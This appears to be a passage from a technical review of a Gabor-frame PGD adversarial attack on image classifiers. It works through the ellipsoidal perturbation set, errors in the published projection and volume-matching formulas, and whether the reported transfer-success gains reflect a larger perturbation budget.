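$$\|\Psi\delta\|_D^2 = \delta^T M\delta, \qquad M = \Psi^*D\Psi,$$

so the problem becomes

$$\max_\delta\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta^TM\delta \le \varepsilon^2.$$

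If the frame is complex, $M$ can have an imaginary part, but that part cancels in $\delta^TM\delta$ for real $\delta$, so from here on $M$ means its real part. The set is an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors of $M$, and the axis for eigenvalue $\mu$ has half-length $\varepsilon/\sqrt\mu$. Different frames and weights that give the same $M$ define the same attack.

Ellipsoidal perturbation sets predate this attack. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) limits $\|\Omega\delta\|_p$ for a general matrix $\Omega$, which covers this attack's set when $p = 2$ and $\Omega^T\Omega = M$. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) runs PGD on an ellipsoid of inputs to a face generator, shaped so that the generated face keeps its identity. Kouni and colleagues add a way to derive $M$ from a Gabor frame.

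### Weights from the average coherence

The weights come from the average coherence, a measure that Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour (2010), in *Why Gabor Frames?*, introduced for a different problem: finding which few columns of a matrix make up a noisy measurement. For $N$ unit vectors it is

$$\nu(\Psi) = \frac{1}{N-1}\max_i\Big|\sum_{j \ne i}\langle\psi_i,\psi_j\rangle\Big|.$$

Overlaps of opposite sign cancel in this sum, so Bajwa and colleagues use it together with the worst-case coherence, the largest single $|\langle\psi_i,\psi_j\rangle|$. In the Mercedes-Benz frame, every vector has an inner product of $-\tfrac12$ with each of the other two, so $\nu = \tfrac12$.

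Kouni and colleagues turn this into one weight per frame vector:

$$d_i = \Big(\tau + \frac{1}{N-1}\Big|\sum_{j=1}^N\langle\psi_i,\psi_j\rangle\Big|\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \tau = 10^{-6}.$$

Unlike the average coherence, the weight does not take a maximum, and it includes the overlap of $\psi_i$ with itself. The constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. Redundant vectors get less weight so that they do not dominate the norm.

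Sometimes this works perfectly. With a second copy of $\psi_1$ added to the Mercedes-Benz frame, the sums are 1 for each copy and $-\tfrac12$ for each of the other two vectors. Ignoring $\tau$, the weights are 3 for the copies and 6 for the others, so $M$ is 9 times the identity and the ellipse caused by the duplicate becomes a disc again.

But the sum compares each $\psi_i$ with a single vector, $s = \psi_1 + \dots + \psi_N$, so the weight depends only on $|\langle\psi_i, s\rangle|$, which changes when a frame vector changes sign. The original three vectors add up to zero, so every weight is $1/\tau$, or a million, and the set is a disc. Replacing $\psi_3$ with $-\psi_3$ only flips the sign of one coefficient, which leaves the squared norm unchanged. Yet the weights become 2, 2 and 1, and the set becomes an ellipse 22% longer along $\psi_3$ than across it. *Two are better than one* (2011)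 studies such sign changes in general. They preserve the lengths of the frame vectors, the worst-case coherence and the largest frame bound, but they can change the average coherence. Any weight built from signed overlaps therefore depends partly on the choice of signs, which is only a convention.

### The step

As *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) describes, PGD can take the steepest step for whichever norm defines the set. For the ellipsoid, the steepest direction solves

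$$\max_u\; g\cdot u \quad\text{subject to}\quad u^TMu \le 1.$$

At the maximum, $g$ must be parallel to the gradient of the constraint, which is $2Mu$. So $u$ is a multiple of $M^{-1}g$, and scaling it to unit size gives

$$u = \frac{M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^TM^{-1}g}}.$$

The attack moves from $\delta^k$ to $\tilde\delta = \delta^k + \gamma u$. If $M$ is the identity, this is the ordinary ℓ2 step.

For example, let $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, \tfrac14)$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $g = (1, 1)$. The set is an ellipse with half-lengths $\tfrac12$ and 2. Here $M^{-1}g = (\tfrac14, 4)$ and $g^TM^{-1}g = 4.25$, so $u = (0.121, 1.940)$. An attack that starts at zero with $\gamma = 1$ lands on the edge of the ellipse and needs no projection. To first order, this raises the loss by $\sqrt{4.25} \approx 2.06$, while following the plain gradient to the edge, at $(0.485, 0.485)$, raises it by only 0.97. The attack's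 step raises the loss more because both coordinates increase it equally fast, but the ellipse extends four times as far along the second.

### The projection

When $\tilde\delta$ falls outside the ellipsoid, the attack replaces it with the nearest allowed point in ordinary Euclidean distance. Setting the gradient of

$$\tfrac12\|\delta' - \tilde\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda\big(\delta'^TM\delta' - \varepsilon^2\big)$$

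to zero gives

$$\delta' = (I + 2\lambda M)^{-1}\tilde\delta.$$

In the eigenbasis of $M$, this divides each component $\zeta_i$ of $\tilde\delta$ by $1 + 2\lambda\mu_i$, so the most tightly limited directions shrink the most. The number $\lambda$ has to put the result exactly on the surface, which means solving

$$\varphi(\lambda) = \sum_i\frac{\mu_i\zeta_i^2}{(1+2\lambda\mu_i)^2} - \varepsilon^2 = 0.$$

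The function $\varphi$ is positive at zero and decreases steadily towards $-\varepsilon^2$, so it has exactly one root. The attack finds it by bisection, halving an interval that contains the root until the interval is small enough.

A second step in the example, with the same gradient and step size, gives $\tilde\delta = (0.243, 3.881)$. Bisection can start from $\varphi(0) = 3$ and $\varphi(2) = -0.06$. The midpoint gives $\varphi(1) = 0.68$, so the root lies between 1 and 2, and further halving narrows it to $\lambda \approx 1.882$. The two coordinates shrink by factors of 16.06 and 1.94, so the new perturbation is $(0.015, 1.999)$.

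If the loss is linear with gradient $(1,1)$, that point is worse than the previous one. The first step had already reached the best point in the set, with a gain of 2.06, and the second step reduced the gain to 2.01. This happens because the step is steepest in the norm of $M$, while the projection is nearest in Euclidean distance. With a constant gradient, repeated steps converge to a multiple of $M^{-2}g$ instead of $M^{-1}g$, so they favour the long axes too strongly. The reduction in gain is small here, but for the gradient $(8,1)$ the iteration would settle at a gain of 2.48 when 4.47 is possible.

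Using the same distance measure for the step and the projection fixes this. An attacker can combine the Euclidean projection with the plain gradient step that *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* uses, or keep the step $u$ and measure distance with $M$ in the projection too. With the second option, the projection multiplies $\tilde\delta$ by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\tilde\delta^TM\tilde\delta}$, which needs no bisection, and the attack is ordinary ℓ2 PGD in the stretched coordinates $M^{1/2}\delta$.

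Kouni and colleagues prove the formulas for the step and the projection, including that $\lambda$ exists and is unique. They also describe the perturbation after the last iteration as the solution to the maximisation problem, but this does not follow from their proofs. The projection only finds the nearest allowed point, and no result in the paper shows that the iteration reaches the global maximum of a network's loss. The linear example shows that the iteration can miss the maximum even when there is only one.

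### Two-dimensional images

The derivation so far treats the perturbation as a single list. For images, Kouni and colleagues treat each colour channel as an $n \times n$ matrix $\Delta$ and apply the frame and the weights along the rows and the columns. The limit becomes

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Delta^TM\Delta M) \le \varepsilon^2,$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The steepest step carries over correctly. For a gradient matrix $G$ it is

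$$\frac{M^{-1}GM^{-1}}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G^TM^{-1}GM^{-1})}}.$$

(The printed formula leaves out the trace, presumably by mistake, so its denominator is a matrix instead of a number.)

The projection does not carry over. The paper gives it as

$$\Delta' = (I+2\lambda M)^{-1}\,\Delta\,(I+2\lambda M)^{-1}$$

and says that this follows easily from the one-dimensional proof. But minimising the distance $\|\Delta' - \Delta\|_F$ (the square root of the sum of squared entries) under the new limit leads to

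$$\Delta' + 2\lambda M\Delta'M = \Delta.$$

The eigenbasis of $M$ makes the difference easy to see. Write $Z_{ij}$ for the entries of $\Delta$ in that basis and $Z'_{ij}$ for those of $\Delta'$. The correct projection and the printed formula are then

$$Z'_{ij} = \frac{Z_{ij}}{1+2\lambda\mu_i\mu_j} \qquad\text{and}\qquad Z'_{ij} = \frac{Z_{ij}}{(1+2\lambda\mu_i)(1+2\lambda\mu_j)}.$$

The second denominator expands to $1 + 2\lambda(\mu_i+\mu_j) + 4\lambda^2\mu_i\mu_j$, and in general no choice of $\lambda$ makes the two denominators equal for every entry. The step works for a product of a row operation and a column operation because the inverse splits into two factors. After adding the identity, the inverse no longer splits this way.

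This example again uses $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, \tfrac14)$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, with a perturbation whose four entries are all 1. The table shows each formula's result when $\lambda$ is chosen to put that result on the surface of the set.

| | Correct projection | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Entry with $\mu_i\mu_j = 16$ | 0.096 | 0.196 |
| Each entry with $\mu_i\mu_j = 1$ | 0.630 | 0.411 |
| Entry with $\mu_i\mu_j = \tfrac1{16}$ | 0.965 | 0.860 |
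| Distance from the starting point | 1.045 | 1.166 |

The printed formula gives a result about 12% farther away than necessary because it reduces the most restricted entry too little, so the others must be reduced more to compensate.

This error does not invalidate the measured success rates. As long as the bisection enforces the two-dimensional limit, every perturbation the attack returns is allowed, and any that fools the model is a real failure. An inexact projection would more likely weaken the attack than strengthen it. The error matters for the theory because the paper presents its attacks as projections onto the set but proves this only for one-dimensional signals, and all its experiments use images.

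The correct version is no harder to compute, because $M$ is the same for every image and the attacker can find its eigenvectors once. Each projection then rotates $\Delta$ into the eigenbasis, divides entry $(i, j)$ by $1 + 2\lambda\mu_i\mu_j$, and rotates back. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the rotations take about 135 million multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion for one forward pass through a ResNet-50.

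The published attack also takes little compute. Kouni and colleagues ran 20 iterations, the same number as for Fourier PGD, on NVIDIA A100 and H100 processors, with batches of 8 images for ImageNet and 32 for CIFAR-100. They report an average running time below 20 minutes, except for the transfer tests of AutoAttack, which took far longer. The extra work over Fourier PGD is applying $M^{-1}$ to the gradient and projecting. The bisection takes very little computation.

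### The published settings

The shape of the ellipsoid depends on the window $g$ and the steps $\alpha$ and $\beta$ between neighbouring positions and frequencies. The window is the Hann window, a smooth bump that falls to zero at both ends:

$$g_j = \tfrac12\Big(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi j}{n-1}\Big), \qquad j = 0,\dots,n-1.$$

The position step is 1 and the frequency step is $n/2$, which is 16 for CIFAR-100 ($n = 32$) and 112 for ImageNet ($n = 224$). The frame therefore has $2n$ vectors along each axis, so its redundancy is 2 per axis and 4 for the whole image.

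*Star DGT* (Kouni, Rauhut and Theoharis, 2021), an earlier paper on removing noise from speech, says that the two steps can be chosen only by experiment, and it tries several pairs. The attack paper gives results for one pair per dataset. It argues that a position step of 1 captures fine local structure and that the frequency step gives a balanced resolution.

With a frequency step of $n/2$ there are only two frequencies, zero and the highest one the pixel grid can represent. The factor $e^{2\pi i\beta pj/n}$ reduces to $(-1)^{pj}$ with $p = 0$ or 1, so the frame contains only real vectors, namely the bump at every position and the same bumps with every second value negated. The bump spans the whole width of the image and hardly changes when moved by one pixel, so the fine position step mostly adds near-duplicates. For $n = 32$, two neighbouring bumps scaled to unit length have an inner product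 of 0.993.

The paper does not specify what happens when a shifted window runs off the edge of the image. The standard definition of a finite Gabor frame, as in *Robustness to noise and erasures of Gabor frames in finite dimensions* (2025), uses cyclic shifts, so the window wraps around to the other side. Cutting the window off at the edge would not work with these settings because the Hann window is zero at its first sample. Every vector would then be zero at the first pixel, so the vectors would not form a frame and $M$ would have no inverse.

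With cyclic shifts, one can work out the set by hand. The numbers in the rest of this section were calculated independently from the published settings. Kouni and colleagues do not report them, and their code may differ from the description.

All the weights are equal. Let $G$ be the sum of the window's values, which is $(n-1)/2$. Adding up all the frame vectors gives $2G$ at every even pixel and zero at every odd one. The overlap of a frame vector with this sum is therefore $2G$ times the total of its values at even pixels. Because the window is symmetric and $n$ is even, that total is $G/2$ for every vector, so every overlap is $G^2$. With unit vectors and $n = 32$, every weight is about 3.05, and the weighting only rescales the budget. The average coherence of this frame is 0.31. Bajwa and colleagues prove a bound that would limit it to at most 0.03 for a complete Gabor frame of $n^2$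 vectors whose window has the same magnitude everywhere.

Equal weights make $M$ a multiple of the frame operator $\Psi^*\Psi$. Since the frame contains every shift of its two patterns, this matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row moved along by one. As with the undecimated Haar transform, the set is therefore a frequency-weighted ℓ2 ball. Asipchuk, De Carli and Rodriguez (2026), in *Block-equivalent finite Gabor frames*, prove a formula for the eigenvalues, which here gives, at frequency $f$,

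$$m(f) = |\hat g(f)|^2 + |\hat g(f - n/2)|^2,$$

where $\hat g$ is the unscaled Fourier transform of the window. The table gives these eigenvalues for $n = 32$, before the vectors are scaled to unit length. The last column shows how large a wave the set allows, compared with a uniform change of brightness that has the same Euclidean length at the limit.

| Cycles per 32 pixels | Eigenvalue $m(f)$ | Relative room |
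|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) and 16 (alternating pixels) | 240.25 | 1 |
| 1 and 15 | 65.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 and 14 | 0.033 | 86 |
| 4 and 12 | 0.0012 | 446 |
| 8 (one wave every four pixels) | 0.00011 | 1,483 |

Scaling the vectors and applying the equal weights multiplies every eigenvalue by the same number, so the last column stays the same.

On an image, the eigenvalues along the two axes multiply. The eigenvalue for a wave that repeats every four pixels in both directions is about 2.2 million times that for a uniform brightening, and the steepest step amplifies the gradient accordingly. If the gradient were equally strong at all frequencies, waves that repeat every 3.2 to 5.3 pixels along both axes would make up about 92% of the step's squared length.

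These extreme values come from an incidental detail of the window's formula. A Hann window with $n$ in place of $n-1$ in its formula has only three nonzero Fourier coefficients. Asipchuk and colleagues show that a Gabor system with two frequencies needs at least $n/2$ nonzero coefficients to be a frame, so the attack would fail. PyTorch, which Kouni and colleagues used, returns the version with $n$ by default. With $n-1$, the cosine completes its cycle in 31 pixels instead of 32. This mismatch produces small nonzero coefficients at all the other frequencies, which determine where the ellipsoid is longest.

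For ImageNet the eigenvalues vary even more widely, from about 12,432 down to 0.00000004, a ratio of about 300 billion. PyTorch's default floating-point numbers have about seven significant digits, too few to represent such a matrix accurately. Unless the code uses higher precision or handles the frequencies separately, rounding errors would partly determine the shape of the set.

The attack also depends heavily on the sign convention. The paper's definition shifts the window first and then multiplies it by the wave. Reversing the order only flips the signs of half of the alternating vectors, but the alternating vectors then have zero overlap with the sum of the frame, and their weights jump from 3.05 to a million. For $n = 32$, the set would then be longest for waves that repeat every 16 pixels instead of every four.

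### Does redundancy localise the attack?

Kouni and colleagues attribute their attack's strength to the frame's overcompleteness, which they say allows "simultaneous localization across space, frequency, and orientation". If the description of the settings is accurate, this perturbation set allows localization only in frequency.

Frequency weights treat all positions alike. A perturbation may still concentrate around an object or an edge, but this results from the gradient of the model's loss and can happen in any pixel attack. The set also doesn't fully distinguish orientations. A wave and its mirror image along the opposite diagonal have the same frequencies along each axis, so they get the same limit. Gabor frames can usually distinguish the two because their waves are complex, but with only two frequencies the waves are real, so the frames can't distinguish them.

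The weights make the set highly selective in frequency. Using the same weights with an ordinary Fourier transform would give exactly the same set, so the selectivity does not come from the frame's redundancy. The frame is used only to choose the weights. The attack is related to the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack by Faghri and colleagues, but uses the ℓ2 norm.

Kouni and colleagues want perturbations that align with the frame's patterns, but their recipe allows the largest perturbations in the directions where the frame responds least. This frame consists of wide bumps and alternating wide bumps, so the largest allowed perturbations are waves of intermediate width, which resemble neither.

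They add that Gabor frames lead to norms close to human perception, which is doubtful for these settings. The eigenvalues are the same at $f$ and at $16 - f$, so the set restricts a fine checkerboard of single pixels exactly as tightly as an equally large change in overall brightness, even though people notice the brightness change far more easily.

Asipchuk and colleagues show that when the position step is above 1, the frame operator in the Fourier basis splits into blocks as large as the step instead of being diagonal. With equal weights, the set could then favour some positions over their neighbours, though only in a pattern that repeats across every image.

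To test the role of redundancy directly, one could rerun the attack with the weights $m(f)$ on a plain Fourier transform, keeping the step, the projection and the budget the same. If the code matches the paper, the perturbations should be the same up to rounding. If they differ, the code builds a different set from the one the paper describes, and an explanation of the attack's success would have to start from the set the code builds.

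## How well the Gabor-frame attack works, and at what perturbation size

In tests by Kouni and colleagues on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the attack fooled unseen models far more often than two established attacks did. It is harder to establish whether this is because the attack is better or because its perturbation is larger.

For each dataset they used a group of ordinarily trained models and a group of defended models, with architectures ranging from convolutional networks to transformers. The defended models came from the collection that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues released with their *RobustBench* leaderboard (2020). These models were adversarially trained, and some had a further defence. One is the feature-suppressing step of *MeanSparse* (2024), which raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack on every model its developers tried. Another is MixedNUTS, which Bunzel describes as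 a hybrid of a robust and a non-robust classifier.

The baselines were AutoAttack and the Fourier PGD of Zhang and colleagues. Both were limited to ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, and both used the settings recommended in their own papers. The attacks in AutoAttack can take about 100 steps, compared with 20 for Fourier PGD and the Gabor-frame attack, so AutoAttack's weaker results were not due to a lack of computation.

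Each figure in the table is the transfer success in percent, averaged over all pairs of different source and target models within one group.

| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

The Gabor-frame attack beats the better baseline by about 31 to 41 percentage points everywhere except on ordinary CIFAR-100 models, where AutoAttack already transfers well. Kouni and colleagues repeated every experiment at least ten times with different random seeds. They report a typical standard deviation below 0.05 "in absolute accuracy", which would be five percentage points if they measure accuracy as a fraction. Even then, most of the leads are far too large to be due to chance.

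When the source and the target are the same model, the attacks' success rates are much closer. Kouni and colleagues describe their attack's white-box success on ordinary models as nearly ideal and almost identical to AutoAttack's, and its success on defended models as consistently high. White-box results on ordinary models can't show which of two strong attacks is better, because both fool the model on almost every image. The case for the Gabor-frame attack therefore depends mainly on its transfer results and on the assumption that the three attacks had comparable budgets.

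### Matching budgets by volume

A limit of 4/255 on each pixel and a limit on $\delta^TM\delta$ are in different units, so Kouni and colleagues gave the ellipsoid defined by the second limit the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball. They set the ellipsoid's budget to $\eta\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the baselines' budget and $\eta$ is a scaling factor.

Let $d$ be the number of values in the perturbation. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, so its volume is $(2\varepsilon)^d$. The ellipsoid is a stretched ball. If $V_d$ is the volume of the ball of radius 1, the condition is

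$$(2\varepsilon)^d = \frac{V_d\,(\eta\varepsilon)^d}{\sqrt{\det M}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \eta = 2\left(\frac{\sqrt{\det M}}{V_d}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The unit ball has volume $V_d = \pi^{d/2}/\Gamma(d/2+1)$, and Stirling's formula approximates the gamma function as $\Gamma(d/2+1) \approx \sqrt{\pi d}\,(d/2e)^{d/2}$. Substituting both gives

$$\eta \approx \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi e}}\;\big(\pi d\,\det M\big)^{1/2d},$$

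which is the formula in the paper. For an ordinary ℓ2 ball $M$ is the identity, and the second factor is practically 1. The ℓ2 ball with the volume of the ℓ∞ ball therefore has radius

$$r \approx 0.484\,\sqrt d\;\varepsilon.$$

A CIFAR image has $d = 3072$, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of about 0.84.

Using the formula on images takes some care. Kouni and colleagues write it with $n$, which elsewhere in the derivation is the length of a one-dimensional signal, and with the $n \times n$ matrix $M$. One colour channel has $n^2$ values, and its limit $\mathrm{tr}(\Delta^TM\Delta M) \le \varepsilon^2$ belongs to a matrix of size $n^2 \times n^2$. The correct factor for a channel is therefore about $0.484\,n\,(\det M)^{1/n}$. Calculated from the published settings, that is 0.034 for CIFAR-100. Putting the side length 32 and the small matrix into the printed formula gives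 0.138, so the ellipsoid would be four times too large in every direction. For ImageNet it would be about 270 times too large. Kouni and colleagues say that they computed $\eta$ separately for each dataset, but they do not report its value. (For ImageNet the determinant of the small matrix is around $10^{-1600}$, too small for any standard floating-point number, so the code would have to work with its logarithm.)

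The rest of this section assumes that they matched the volumes correctly.

Kouni and colleagues call volume matching common practice, citing *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (Araujo, Meunier and colleagues, 2020). That paper uses equal volumes to choose attack budgets on CIFAR-10, arriving at 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 0.8 for ℓ2. These values also happened to be about the largest that avoided visible changes.

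Even when the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls had equal volume, PGD found longer perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball. Araujo and colleagues measured an average ℓ2 length of 0.83 for the ℓ2 attack. For the ℓ∞ attack, the average was 1.40 on an ordinary model and 1.64 on a model trained against ℓ2 perturbations. The ℓ∞ perturbations are longer because the corners of the ℓ∞ ball are about twice as far from the centre as the surface of the ℓ2 ball. Araujo and colleagues also prove a bound on the overlap between the two balls, which share at most one part in $10^{578}$ of their volume in 3,072 dimensions.

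A closer precedent for ellipsoids is *ANCER* (2021), which compares them with balls by the $d$-th root of their volume. The regions there are certificates, within which a classifier provably does not change its answer. Volume is a natural measure for certificates because a larger one covers more perturbations. It suits attacks less well, because an attacker needs only one good perturbation and the volume of a set is a poor measure of how far its farthest point lies.

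In high dimensions, volume can be a very poor measure of an attacker's freedom. For example, a ball in 1,024 dimensions, the number of pixels in one CIFAR colour channel, keeps the same volume if it is stretched a thousandfold along one axis and shortened by 0.7% along each of the other 1,023. The attacker gains almost complete freedom in one direction and loses very little in the others.

### Equal volume favours elongated sets

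Suppose the ellipsoid has half-lengths $a_1, \dots, a_d$, and let $g_1, \dots, g_d$ be the components of the loss gradient along its axes. To first order, the best perturbation in the ellipsoid raises the loss by

$$\sqrt{a_1^2g_1^2 + \dots + a_d^2g_d^2}.$$

Now let the gradient have length 1 and point in a random direction. Each $g_i^2$ then averages $1/d$, so the average squared gain is the mean of the squared half-lengths. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means,

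$$\frac{a_1^2 + \dots + a_d^2}{d} \;\ge\; \big(a_1^2\cdots a_d^2\big)^{1/d} = r^2,$$

where $r$ is the radius of the ball with the same volume. The two sides are equal only if all the half-lengths are.

The ellipse from the previous section, with half-lengths ½ and 2, has the same area as the disc of radius 1. Its average squared gain is (0.25 + 4)/2 = 2.125, against 1 for the disc, because the long axis raises the average more than the short axis lowers it.

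This result does not depend on any property of the attacked model. On random gradients, an elongated ellipsoid outperforms a ball of equal volume whichever way its axes point. A higher success rate at equal volume is therefore not by itself evidence that Gabor frames match what networks are sensitive to.

But the baselines used the ℓ∞ ball, which also does better than an ℓ2 ball of the same volume. A set's mean width is the average distance it extends in a random direction, which equals the average first-order gain for a gradient of length 1. In *Optimal mean width and metric entropy estimates for convex bodies*, Paouris and Pathak (2026) recall Urysohn's inequality, which states that no convex set has a smaller mean width than the ball of equal volume. For the ℓ∞ ball the gain is $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, which averages about $0.80\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ for random directions. This is $\sqrt e$,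 or 1.65, times the average gain of $0.484\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ for the ℓ2 ball of equal volume. A mildly elongated ellipsoid of that volume would therefore still have a smaller average gain than the baselines' ℓ∞ ball.

The published settings give a strongly elongated ellipsoid. The table compares sizes for one colour channel, calculated from the eigenvalues of $M$ assuming cyclic shifts and exact arithmetic. Kouni and colleagues don't report these numbers.

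| ℓ2 distance from the centre | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the ℓ∞ ball | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Surface of the ℓ2 ball of equal volume | 0.49 | 1.7 |
| Ellipsoid, root-mean-square half-length | 10 | 21 |
| Ellipsoid, longest half-length | 37 | 77 |

On random gradients, the ellipsoid's average first-order gain would be about 13 times the ℓ∞ ball's on CIFAR-100 and about 8 times on ImageNet.

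Real gradients are not random, and a model that responded only to overall brightness would be nearly immune to this ellipsoid. On a CIFAR channel, the ℓ∞ ball can gain at most 1.0 times the length of the gradient. But the ellipsoid matches this if only 0.07% of the gradient's squared length belongs to waves that repeat every four pixels in both directions, where the ellipsoid's axes are longest.

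Lengths like these also make the first-order estimate meaningless as a prediction. Turning an entire CIFAR channel from black to white is a change of length 32, so the ellipsoid's longest axis, at 37, does not fit inside the space of valid images. If the code builds this set, $\varepsilon$ is almost certainly not what keeps the perturbations small.

### What happened when the budget doubled

Kouni and colleagues also ran all three attacks with twice the budget, so we can check this. The table shows average transfer success in percent, with the change from the original budget in brackets.

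| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 75.4 (+0.9) | 63.5 (+0.1) | 96.9 (+0.4) | 83.8 (−1.3) |
| AutoAttack | 44.0 (+10.4) | 41.6 (+10.7) | 89.6 (−0.5) | 64.9 (+20.5) |
| Fourier PGD | 42.7 (+9.9) | 39.7 (+7.6) | 77.6 (+3.4) | 58.5 (+12.5) |

With the budget doubled, AutoAttack improved by at least ten points in three of the four groups and Fourier PGD improved in all four, while the Gabor-frame attack hardly changed. Kouni and colleagues treat its continued lead as further support for their method. The baselines indeed did not close the gap, and in every group AutoAttack with twice the budget still transferred less often than the Gabor-frame attack with the original budget.

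But a success rate that stays flat as the budget grows is a warning sign. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a widely used checklist for such experiments, recommends verifying that success rises with the budget and that large distortions bring accuracy down to random guessing. Other attacks behave this way. In *SDM* (2026), the success of APGD, the improved PGD inside AutoAttack, against an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model rises from 59.6% to 99.5% as the ℓ∞ budget goes from 4/255 to 24/255, and from 61.2% to almost 100% as the ℓ2 budget goes from 0.5 to 3.0. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), the Parsimonious Attack, which only queries the model, succeeds 27% of the time at 1/255 and every time at 32/255.

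These results are for attacks aimed directly at the model under test. Transfer success may not rise as steadily, because a perturbation that exploits the source model more fully may work less well on the target. AutoAttack's transfer success fell by half a point on ordinary CIFAR-100 models. The Gabor-frame attack was close to its ceiling on those models, since random guessing among a hundred classes is wrong 99% of the time. Neither point explains why the Gabor-frame attack stayed at 63% on robust ImageNet models while AutoAttack gained almost eleven points.

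The most likely explanation is that $\varepsilon$ was not limiting the attack. If twenty steps end well inside the ellipsoid, enlarging the ellipsoid does not change the result. That would happen if the step size $\gamma$ was small compared with the budget and did not grow with it. Kouni and colleagues give the number of steps in their experimental details, but no value for $\gamma$.

Alternatively, the perturbations may have been so large that only the final clipping to valid pixel values limited their size. This does not fit the ImageNet results well, because perturbations that large would ruin the images, and the attack's success rate should then approach 99.9%, the error rate of random guessing among a thousand classes.

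A third possibility is that the limit did constrain the attack and transfer had plateaued. The published figures can't rule this out, but the extra room in the ellipsoid would have to be useless against other models in all four groups, even though Kouni and colleagues chose the ellipsoid's shape because they expected it to exploit weaknesses that models share.

If $\varepsilon$ did not bind, the labels 4/255 and 8/255 describe only the baselines. The size of the Gabor perturbations then depended on the step size and the number of steps, and volume matching had no effect on the comparison. This could favour the attack, since a much smaller ellipsoid might give the same success rates, but nobody has published results that show where success starts to fall.

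The white-box scores on RobustBench show roughly how unusual the transfer results are. According to Bunzel, the ImageNet models on the leaderboard average 46.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, and the CIFAR-100 models average 32.12% at 8/255. The models therefore misclassify about 53% and 68% of images when AutoAttack has full access to them. Kouni and colleagues report 63.4% and 85.1% for the Gabor-frame attack without access to the target. They tested only some of these models, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, a transferred perturbation should normally do worse than a white-box attack over the same set, and AutoAttack already searches the ℓ∞ ball thoroughly. Many of the successful Gabor perturbations must then lie outside that ball. This would be expected from a set of another shape, but the comparison doesn't show whether the perturbations are also larger.

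### Structural similarity as evidence of equal visibility

Kouni and colleagues assess perturbation size with SSIM, the structural similarity index. In their examples, images from the Gabor-frame attack have higher SSIM than those from either baseline on both ordinary and defended models, though they call the difference on ordinary models mild. They conclude that the attack is more effective without sacrificing image quality.

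This evidence has some weight. Consider a window in which the image has standard deviation $\sigma$, and add a perturbation with standard deviation $s$ that is uncorrelated with the image and leaves the mean alone. The SSIM of the window becomes

$$\frac{1}{1 + s^2/(2\sigma^2 + c_2)}.$$

The Gabor perturbation can score higher than a baseline only if it is smaller than the baseline's or falls in more textured parts of the image. A harmless-looking change of length 37 could not score higher, so the examples support the view that the attack stayed far inside the ellipsoid.

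These examples do not show that the three attacks were equally visible in the experiments behind the first table. They use the doubled budgets, 8/255 on ImageNet and 16/255 on CIFAR-100, and ℓ∞ attacks tend to use their whole budget. A perturbation that randomly raises or lowers every pixel by 16/255 has an SSIM of only about 0.19 in a perfectly uniform window, so the baselines are easy to beat there. The flat success rates suggest that doubling the budget did not make the Gabor perturbations larger. If so, it lowered only the baselines' SSIM, and the order could be different at the original budgets.

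The SSIM values also accompany example images from individual models, such as, among the ordinary models, a RegNet for ImageNet and a ResNet for CIFAR-100. Averages over the whole test set for every model in the transfer experiments would be stronger evidence. So would the lowest scores, because a good average can include a few badly damaged images.

SSIM is also an imperfect measure of visibility because the formula above depends on the perturbation's strength $s$ but not its frequency. A pattern that alternates at every pixel and a wave that repeats every four pixels score the same if they have the same strength and the window is large enough to contain several cycles. People notice some frequencies much more easily than others, so equal SSIM may not mean equal visibility when an attack favours particular frequencies. For this attack, a visibility estimate based on SSIM could be too high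 or too low.

### Images that the model already misclassified

Kouni and colleagues define success as the rate at which adversarial examples fool the model. This definition leaves open whether the rate includes images that the model misclassified before the attack. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) excludes those images.

Whether to count images the model already misclassified matters most for defended models, which make many mistakes on clean images. Bunzel reports an average clean accuracy on RobustBench of 73.12% for ImageNet and 66.61% for CIFAR-100. If all errors count, a perturbation that changed no predictions would have success rates of 26.9% and 33.4%. AutoAttack's 30.9% on robust ImageNet models is only four percentage points above the ImageNet baseline.

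If the reported rate is $s$, the error rate on clean images is $e$, and the attack never corrects a mistake, then the rate among images the model had classified correctly is $(s - e)/(1 - e)$. The table gives this rate in percent for the robust models at the original budgets, using the RobustBench averages for $e$.

| Attack | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, without clean errors | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, without clean errors |
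|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor frame | 63.4 | 49.9 | 85.1 | 77.6 |
| AutoAttack | 30.9 | 5.5 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| Fourier PGD | 32.1 | 7.1 | 46.0 | 18.9 |

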